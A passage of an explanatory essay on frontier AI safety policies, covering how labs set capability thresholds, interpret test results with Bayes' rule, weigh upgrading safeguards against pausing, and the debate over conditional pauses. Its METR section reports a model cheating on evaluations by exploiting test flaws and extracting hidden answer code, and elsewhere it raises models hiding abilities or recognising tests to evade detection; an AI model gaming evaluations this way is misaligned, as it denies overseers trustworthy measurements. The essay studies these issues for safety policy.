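Critics objected that an alarm at 50% of tasks is a definite condition, whereas "sufficiently far" depends on the company's opinion. Anthropic replied in its change log that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be much too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new rule is probably safer if decision-makers are honest, because uncertainty now leads to stronger safeguards, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

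In version 2.0, Anthropic also demoted the self-replication threshold to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but no longer automatically to higher safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. That may well be right, but the case also shows that the lab can change the threshold as well as the test for it.

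Version 2.1 kept both intervals, and so did version 2.2, in which Anthropic again set the triggers at fourfold and six months.

### Interim measures when the safeguards are late

A lab may find that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards months before it can finish building them. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic allowed interim measures in this case. These had to give the same assurance as the full standard but be faster or simpler to put in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve them and had to share their plan with the board and the trust.

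For deployment, Anthropic could block certain answers, send questions on dangerous subjects to a weaker model or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. For containment, it could move the model's weights to an isolated network used for nothing else.

The isolated network could greatly shorten a lab's exposure. In the invented timeline from the previous section, the lab confirms the crossing on day 60 and finishes its upgrade on day 180. If it can move the weights to an isolated network in ten days, and that network meets the ASL-3 standard, the exposure lasts 70 days instead of 180, though the lab's staff will probably find the model harder to use.

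If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from customers and replace it with a weaker one, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. This was stricter than the 2023 text, under which executives would only meet to decide whether the danger merited deletion. But Anthropic expected to need such restrictions only rarely, because interim measures would usually be available. The promise therefore depends heavily on what counts as "the same level of assurance", which was judged by the same two people who approved the measures.

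To prevent a way around the rule, Anthropic also said it would not train another model as capable as the one that required ASL-3 security while it lacked that security. It would compare the new model with the old one during pretraining and pause training if the new one became as capable. Once ASL-3 security was in place and judged sufficient for the new model, training could continue even if the deployment safeguards were unfinished.

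### Risk Reports in place of a testing schedule

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of setting a compute interval or a numerical buffer. Each report covers its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It describes the test results, the safeguards and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

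Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it discovers that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one.

These rules govern what Anthropic publishes, and the company may well test more often than it publishes. But they no longer set a point during training when the company must stop and test. They apply only once a model is in use, inside or outside the company, and by then its weights already exist. This makes them weaker for containment than the fourfold rule.

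The reporting interval is also long relative to the old buffer. At Anthropic's estimated historical pace of 35-fold a year, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold in three months and almost sixfold in six. A model just below the old trigger could therefore be followed by one at the edge of danger within a single reporting period. If AI doubled the pace of progress, as described in the threshold for automated research, this could happen in three months. Models advance in steps rather than at a steady rate, so these figures are only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

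In a note to its threshold for automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. These would restore part of the buffer's function. The difficulty of ruling out in 2026 that a model had crossed the automated research threshold suggests that they are overdue.

Version 3 does better on who judges an alarm. Outside reviewers must examine a nearly unredacted Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review in other cases. GovAI thought the new reports were valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

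### Early warnings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts with automated tests of abilities that stand in for a dangerous one. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High or Critical capability level. A model that reaches this score can go through slower, more detailed testing, and an internal advisory group weighs the evidence.

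An indicative threshold gives OpenAI a definite signal, as the 50% rule did for Anthropic in 2023. But it indicates that a model may have already crossed the danger threshold, and it has no stated safety margin. That may be good enough at the High level. The Critical level calls for safeguards during development, so a signal that arrives with the crossing is too late. OpenAI was in this position with Astra in August 2026.

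Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the 2023 scheme. The company runs early-warning evaluations with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The buffer *b* therefore depends on the planned interval *i* between tests, as it should, because a longer interval requires a larger buffer. Google DeepMind still has to estimate how quickly its models will improve between tests, and it faces the same unmeasured gains and the same possibility that a model will recognise the test.

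## Turning test results into a probability of crossing

An early-warning test gives a lab a score. To decide whether to upgrade its safeguards, the lab has to turn that score into a probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Three probabilities are easy to confuse here:

- the chance that the next model crosses the threshold;
- the chance that the lab's tests trigger on it;
- the chance that serious harm follows.

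The 10% in Vaniver's example was the chance that the tests would trigger. To convert that into the chance of a crossing, researchers need the tests' error rates. Suppose the tests catch 80% of crossings and wrongly trigger on 5% of models that haven't crossed the threshold (both numbers are invented). A 10% chance of a trigger then implies about a 7% chance of a crossing. If the tests instead wrongly trigger on 10% of models that haven't crossed, false alarms account for the whole 10%, and the implied chance of a crossing is zero.

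*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold without ever causing harm.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. Take a lab that gives its next model a 10% chance of crossing. Its test catches 80% of true crossings and wrongly triggers on 10% of safe models, meaning those that have not crossed. Out of 1,000 models in this position, the results would look like this:

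| | Test triggers | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not crossed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The test triggers on 170 models, of which 80 have crossed, so a trigger raises the probability that a model has crossed from 10% to about 47%. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 have crossed, so a pass lowers the probability to about 2.4%. More than half the triggers are false alarms, even though the test correctly passes 90% of safe models, because there are nine safe models for each one that has crossed.

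In general, let *p* be the probability before testing, *s* the share of crossings that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models on which it wrongly triggers. The probability of a crossing after a pass is then:

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If the probability that a model has crossed the threshold starts at 10%, the test must catch about 92% of crossings for a pass to bring that probability below 1%. Reducing false alarms hardly helps. A test that catches 80% of crossings and has no false alarms would still leave a 2.2% probability of crossing after a pass.

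The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability before testing | After a pass | After a trigger | Share of crossings the test must catch for a pass to leave 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 14% | 55% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% | 92% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 18% | 89% | 99% |

A lab has to judge this starting probability from how close the previous model came to the threshold and how big the next training run is, because the test cannot supply it. A lab keen to launch has a reason to pick a low figure. Nobody knows the detection rate either, because measuring it would require models that had already crossed the threshold, as would measuring the safety buffer.

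A safety buffer raises both a test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If the probability of a crossing was 10% before testing, and a test with a buffer caught 95% of crossings but also triggered on 30% of safe models, the probability would fall to about 0.8% after a pass and rise to only 26% after a trigger. The buffer therefore makes the test better at ruling out a crossing but worse at confirming one.

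### Why several passes add less than they seem to

Labs usually run many tests, but multiplying their error rates is valid only if the tests err independently. If two tests each missed 20% of crossings independently, only 4% of crossings would get past both, and passing both would lower the probability of a crossing from 10% to about 0.5%.

But similar tests tend to fail together, because weak prompts, missing tools or a model that hides its ability can make all of them miss a crossing. If half of the missed crossings in the example have a shared cause like this, the probability of a crossing is about 1.5% after two passes and still about 1.5% after a third. If the second test only repeats the first, the probability stays at 2.4%.

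Adding tests also produces more false alarms. If three independent tests each trigger on 10% of safe models, 27% of safe models will trigger at least one. A lab therefore learns more from a test that would give wrong results for a different reason, such as an experiment with human users, than from another set of automated questions.

### Showing a crossing and ruling one out

A lab might want the probability that a model has crossed the danger threshold to be at least 95% before it declares a crossing, and below 1% before it rules one out. In the worked example, the probability is 47% after a trigger and 2.4% after a pass, so neither result is enough to declare a crossing or rule one out.

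The decision then always depends on who has the burden of proof, whatever the test result. The lab keeps its existing safeguards if somebody has to show that the model has crossed the threshold, but upgrades them if the lab has to rule a crossing out. Anthropic took on the burden in October 2024, so it gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model needed them.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out that missing a capability can lead to a dangerous decision, while an overly strict test restricts useful models and may make people less willing to believe a later warning. They want decision-makers to agree on thresholds while the tests are being designed, and to choose thresholds clear enough that experts will agree on whether a result exceeds them.

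Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A version of the model without trained refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for it to distinguish between them. These are good reasons to distrust the test. A saturated test has a high false-alarm rate, so a trigger should still raise the probability of a crossing, but only slightly. An inconclusive result leads to stronger safeguards only if the lab has to rule out a crossing.

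### A laboratory trial with novices

Thresholds for biological weapons often depend on how much a model helps someone with little training. The most direct way to measure this is to give a model to some novices and not others, then compare how they perform. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

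From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a BSL-2 laboratory in Massachusetts over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

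The participants received no training beyond safety rules and a short introduction to language models. They had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a laboratory virus, three tasks that together represent the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

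Participants with models appeared to do better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of participants without models, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

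The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Such a null result can prove little. If we treat the trial as a simple pass-or-fail test with a 5% false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule implies that someone who had put a 10% chance on the models doubling the odds should lower it to about 7% after the null result. A 10% chance on a tripling should fall to about 3%.

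Even an exact answer might not have settled the safety level. Anthropic's current threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but it gives no multiplier, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a multiplier of 1.4 is significant.

Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Many participants struggled to get good answers from the models, and 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. But the trial also made the task easier by sparing participants the work of buying materials and setting up a laboratory. The results are for models from mid-2025. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, without claiming to have shown this ability.

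### METR's three readings of one model

METR often measures a model's ability in software and research by its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

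The measurement depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

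The disagreement comes from the choice of what to count as success, so running the same tasks more often would not remove it. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with research skill it never demonstrated. If it discards the cheating attempts, it loses all its data on several of the long tasks that would be most informative.

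METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. METR started with a low probability that the model had crossed the threshold, and its own test barely changed that probability. This approach is reasonable while progress stays smooth, but it offers little protection against a model that suddenly breaks from the trend.

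METR had a stronger basis for assessing an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, in line with the trend. It had also already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated research. Even the top of the range was under six hours, so METR could judge the risk low without a precise figure.

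METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary testing before release could not determine which, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

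### Measuring a doubled pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even harder to assess, because no single test of a model corresponds to it. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation.

Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. A year at double the pace would multiply it by 81.

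Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and with the pace it would expect today without that contribution. It can look up past progress, but it has to estimate today's pace without AI because nobody can observe it. It must also judge how much of any acceleration comes from automation and how much from extra staff and computers.

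Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July 2026, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

In September, Anthropic published a different measure, its R&D Automation Index. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

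According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measures and that using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

The index measures shares of work, while the threshold concerns the pace of progress. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead sped up all the work it is involved in, about 90%, by a factor of 2.25, the research would go twice as fast. The published index is compatible with both scenarios. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

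In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards released with it, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close" to substituting for its scientists and engineers and did not meet the test for dramatic acceleration. Any estimate of the acceleration involves so much judgment that it could easily be off by several per cent, so a lab that calculated a factor just below the required 2 could not rule out a crossing.

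Outside reviewers have to combine very different kinds of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on test results, general impressions of Claude Opus 4.6 from its public use, and private results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. There is no agreed way to weigh these against one another, so the threshold fails Gekker and colleagues' requirement that experts be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it.

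### The missing numbers

None of the three labs appears to publish a numerical probability that a model has crossed a threshold or will cross one. The forecasts that Anthropic promised in 2023 were for its executives and board, and version 2.0 of its policy called only for informal forecasts of test results.

Anthropic's current policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after safeguards and how the company will monitor that risk. The policy does not require a probability of crossing. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are test scores, and somebody still has to judge how likely a model with a given score is to be dangerous.

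Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on harm, not capability. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. They also report that under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable and a 1 in a million chance is acceptable.

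AI testing is far from providing that kind of assurance. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold but has only the lower safeguards has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster of that size (another invented number). After a pass in the worked example, the yearly risk is 1% of 2.4%, or about 2.4 in 10,000, which the British rule treats as unacceptable. The test would have to catch about 99.9% of crossings to bring the risk down to 1 in a million.

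Koessler and colleagues do not think labs should base decisions on such calculations yet. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers understand AI systems poorly, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set limits on risk, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. To make estimates harder to manipulate, they suggest breaking a scenario into steps and asking different people to estimate each one.

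Few companies seem to have set such limits in measurable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

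Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These grades cover the commitments in the companies' documents, not what the companies do, and they predate the third version of Anthropic's document. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may still be in development, so the low scores may not be due only to unwillingness.

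A lab could publish the probability Vaniver described, that its tests will trigger on the next model, more easily than a probability of crossing. It would have to fix the tests in advance, but it would know within months whether they had triggered. Outsiders could then check whether forecasts of 10% came true about one time in ten, although this would take years because a lab trains few frontier models. They cannot check a probability of crossing this way if experts still disagree about whether the crossing happened.

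The trial with novices is one reason to want such a track record. In a companion study, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without language models and 27% with them. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without language models and 5.2% with them.

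## Choosing between proceeding, upgrading early and pausing

After estimating the chance of a crossing, a lab can proceed under its existing standard and upgrade only if the tests trigger, put the higher standard in place before training, or pause instead of training. To answer Vaniver's question of whether 10% is low enough to proceed, we assume that the 10% is the chance of a crossing, not just of a trigger.

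### What an early upgrade is worth

The comparison needs five numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the next model crosses the threshold;
- *h*₁, the chance of a catastrophe after a crossing if the lab is still at the lower standard, including the time it takes to notice and catch up;
- *h*₂, the chance of a catastrophe after a crossing if the lab already meets the higher standard;
- *L*, the loss from a catastrophe;
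- *K*, the cost of upgrading early.

If the lab proceeds under the lower standard, its expected loss is *p* × *h*₁ × *L*. If it upgrades first, the expected loss is *p* × *h*₂ × *L*, plus the cost *K*. Upgrading early therefore pays when:

*p*(*h*₁ − *h*₂)*L* > *K*

This example uses *p* = 10%, *h*₁ = 1%, *h*₂ = 0.1%, *L* = $500 billion and *K* = $100 million. The 10% comes from Vaniver and the other values are invented, though $500 billion is on the scale that Anthropic's 2023 policy called catastrophic.

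| | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected loss | Cost of upgrading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed under the lower standard | 0.1% | $500 million | None | $500 million |
| Upgrade, then train | 0.01% | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| Upgrade, then hold off training | None from this model | None | $100 million | $100 million, plus the cost of the pause |

The early upgrade costs $100 million and reduces the expected loss by $450 million. It would be worth its cost at any *p* above about 2.2%, so on these numbers 10% is far too high for the lab to proceed under the lower standard.

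Once the lab has upgraded, a pause can save at most another $50 million. If each day of delay costs the lab $10 million (also an invented figure), a pause stops being worthwhile after five days. With these figures, the answer to Vaniver is that 10% is low enough to train the model, but only after the upgrade.

The result depends heavily on when the upgrade starts. If it takes 120 days and the lab can't train in the meantime, the delay adds $1.2 billion to *K*. The upgrade then costs more than the $450 million it saves, and *p* would have to exceed 29% to justify it. A lab that starts the same work 120 days before the training run is due avoids the delay and pays only the original $100 million.

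### When the answer changes

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Expected loss removed by upgrading | Upgrading pays if *p* exceeds | Most that a further pause can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450 million | 2.2% | $50 million |
| The higher standard barely works (*h*₂ = 0.9%) | $50 million | 20% | $450 million |
| The lab counts only a tenth of the loss | $45 million | 22% | $5 million |
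| 1% of catastrophes kill everyone | $72 billion | 0.014% | $8 billion |

If the higher standard barely makes the model less dangerous, buying the safeguards wastes money, and a pause becomes nine times as valuable as in the original example.

Nobody knows *h*₂ well. Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of Anthropic's new policy, argues in his essay about it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the old policy made the company's models more resistant to jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses. A critic replied that roughly ten hours of effort would still break any model, which is very little compared with the time it takes to build a biological weapon. The critic had spent perhaps five hours on the question and admitted that the claim might be wrong. If the claim is right, *h*₂ is close to *h*₁ for determined attackers, although the safeguards may still stop casual ones.

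The lab's own incentives can also reverse the decision, because a company that goes bankrupt after a disaster loses only what it was worth, and other people bear the rest. If the lab counts only $50 billion of the $500 billion loss, the upgrade is worth $45 million to it, and it won't spend $100 million on it. This is one reason not to leave the decision entirely to labs. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable.

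The last row of the table uses a deliberately low value of $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, a total of $8 quadrillion, and ignores future generations. Even if only one catastrophe in a hundred kills everyone, a pause that eliminates the remaining risk is worth about $8 billion. At $10 million a day, that would pay for a pause of more than two years. But this result depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, and a slightly different guess would justify a pause of two months or twenty years.

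A long pause may also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) quotes Bostrom's argument that the choice is between "different risky trajectories", since people also die if nobody builds superintelligence.

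A LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its conclusions depend on unusual assumptions that Bostrom should have stated at the start. Someone who gives weight to future generations would count extinction as a far greater loss. But Bostrom's point about delay still belongs in the comparison, because a pause would postpone any benefits from the AI.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should take even bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Better safeguards lower *h*₂, but they also make training the next model more attractive.

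Many industries reduce risk beyond the break-even point. Koessler and colleagues describe a British principle dating from 1974, under which a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators have to keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. If that means more than three times the benefits (an invented multiple), the lab in the original example should upgrade at any cost up to $1.35 billion. At a cost of $100 million, it should upgrade whenever *p* exceeds 0.7%. Critics call the principle vague and say it can stifle innovation.

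Regulators often combine this principle with an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable no matter what it would cost to reduce. If the chances in the original example are per year, the lab faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it proceeds and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it upgrades. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances rules out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, so under that limit the lab could not train the model even after upgrading, although the expected costs favour doing so.

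### How a 10% chance adds up

Vaniver's 10% covers a single fourfold rise in effective compute, and a lab that keeps scaling will face the same choice at the next one. If the chance of crossing the threshold is 10% at each of seven such steps, the chance of crossing it by the end is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic once estimated, seven steps would take less than three years. A lab that proceeds every time because 10% seems low would probably cross the threshold within those three years with only the lower standard of safeguards in place.

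To keep the total chance at 10% over seven steps, the lab could accept only about 1.5% at each step. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit should be stricter when it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of accident. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the earlier total of 90. A limit for a single training run likewise needs to be stricter than the limit for the whole series, or a lab can meet it every time while the overall risk keeps growing.

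Repeated steps also reduce the cost of upgrading early. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million builds the safeguards and $40 million runs them until the next step. If the lab is sure to cross the threshold eventually, it must spend the $60 million anyway. Upgrading one step early then costs little more than the $40 million, and is worthwhile at any *p* above about 0.9%.

The chance of crossing the threshold should usually rise with each step as models get closer to it, so a lab that starts with a 10% chance per step may soon face 20% or 30%. By then it may also have less time to finish upgrading its safeguards.

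### What a lab can gain by waiting

A lab may be able to learn more before it commits. If it could find out for certain whether the next model would cross the threshold, it would avoid the $100 million upgrade in 90% of cases. That knowledge would be worth up to $90 million, including the cost of any delay.

Real tests are worth much less. In the previous section's worked example, a pass lowered the probability of a crossing only from 10% to 2.4%. Upgrading is worthwhile above 2.2%, so the lab should upgrade whatever the result, and the test has no value for this decision. If the test caught 92% of crossings instead of 80%, a pass would lower the probability to about 1%. The lab could then skip the upgrade after a pass, and the test would be worth about $46 million.

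These values assume that the lab gets the result before it trains the model, perhaps from a smaller version. If it has to train the full model to find out, the weights will already exist and the lab will have lost much of the benefit of waiting.

Unlike a delay, a theft also can't be reversed. In 2023 Karnofsky pointed out that a stolen model might become more dangerous later, as people found better ways to use it. So a model below today's threshold can still carry some risk, which the simple formula leaves out.

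The benefit of a pause depends almost entirely on what researchers and governments do with the time. If the lab resumes a year later with the same safeguards and knowledge, it faces the same chance of catastrophe as before. The pause reduces the expected loss by *p*(*h*₂ − *h*₃)*L*, where *h*₃ is the chance of catastrophe after a crossing once the pause has ended. If a year of work cut that chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, the pause would reduce the expected loss by $25 million in the original example and by about $4 billion in the version with extinction.

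### What being early costs and what it buys

In practice *K* includes costs that are hard to put in dollars. Karnofsky describes many of them from Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 but gives no figures.

Safeguards also burden users, because the filters that catch dangerous requests block harmless ones too, such as a biologist's ordinary question about a virus. Customers complain or ask for exemptions, and someone has to decide who gets one. The filters also need computing power to check what passes through the model, so engineers have to keep working to make them efficient and fast.

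The biggest drawback may be the staff time required. Karnofsky says the filters involved many departments with different managers and priorities, as well as outside companies that serve Anthropic's models on their own platforms. He is still unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks in a few areas was worth so much effort. In security, Anthropic focused on protecting the model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that this took attention away from duller improvements that would have helped against many other threats.

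An early upgrade can also commit a lab to the wrong safeguards, because the lab has to choose them before it has seen the model. If employees think a measure is unreasonable, they may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. A lab that moves more slowly may also lose ground to its rivals.

A lab that upgrades early can fix its safeguards before it depends on them. Filter errors do little damage at that stage, because a false alarm annoys a customer and a harmful request that the filter misses reaches a model that cannot help much with it. If the lab first turns on its filters after a model crosses the threshold, it has to find their faults while a dangerous model is in use.

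Karnofsky thinks the work on jailbreaks also gave employees habits and skills that will help against more serious misuse. Writing a public report on how the company met the ASL-3 standard showed staff where their protections were weakest. When someone later proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Raising safeguards early may also make a lab more honest about its test results. Anthropic's old policy could have forced the company to pause unilaterally if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A lab that already meets the higher standard loses much less by admitting that a model has crossed the threshold, so it has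 less reason to choose a low value of *p*.

### Conditional pauses or stopping at once

In the cases discussed so far, the lab expects to train the model eventually. After Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, people who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous argued over whether labs should stop scaling immediately or only when their test results required it.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) backed the conditional approach. METR thought good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk if most labs adopted them, but did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

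*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) made the most direct case for this approach. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign for labs and governments to write that condition into their policies. He sympathised with people who want a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic, because companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future gains than money they are already making.

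Hubinger hoped that policies would begin with tests of dangerous abilities and that governments would make them compulsory. Before models became capable of taking over, researchers would have to understand the models' inner workings well enough to show that they were safe. If they failed, labs would have to stop scaling. Critics objected that this plan relied on a solution nobody had found. Hubinger answered that every plan for a good outcome relies on one, and invited them to offer a better plan.

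Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, agreed with the critics that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world. He thought the risk was still low enough that a company with a good plan for detecting and responding to danger could defend continuing. He was less sure about pausing large training runs in Western countries alone, because developers could use more hardware to catch up quickly afterwards if chip production continued, and some work would move to countries with weaker rules. A commenter replied that continued scaling itself attracts investment in chips, and that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical parallel for such a catch-up.

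Karnofsky also said in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or a similarly bad outcome, at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and on the current path. But he feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one that had many loopholes and led to a burst of rapid progress when it ended. He expected conditional pauses to attract much wider support, because people who doubt that models will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if they are wrong.

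Vaniver was not convinced that the conditional approach was much better than stopping, but he considered Anthropic's policy substantially better than scaling without one, and he praised its promise to make sure the company could afford a pause. Personal ties to AI labs were common on all sides of this debate. Vaniver disclosed that he and his spouse had a financial interest in OpenAI, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

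Other critics objected that the conditional approach misplaces the burden of proof. A lab may continue until somebody finds signs of danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first show that their products are safe. They also worried about dangers that nobody had thought to test for. One critic compared a lab that fixes every problem it knows about to a developer who trains a model on its test questions.

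Christiano accepted that unknown dangers were a valid concern, and would have voted for a lower threshold or stricter protections. But he replied that critics would have to persuade labs and governments to accept a shift in the burden of proof, not just declare one. He thought a specific policy helped with this, since outsiders can criticise a stated plan more easily than a vague promise to be safe. A year later, Anthropic moved part of the burden onto itself.

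The two sides also disagreed about how much risk the policies would remove. Christiano thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, the same ratio as *h*₁ to *h*₂ in the worked example. A sceptical commenter forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, mainly because the time gained might not be enough to solve alignment. Christiano answered that he was assuming international regulation and a pause that would last much longer if alignment turned out to be that hard.

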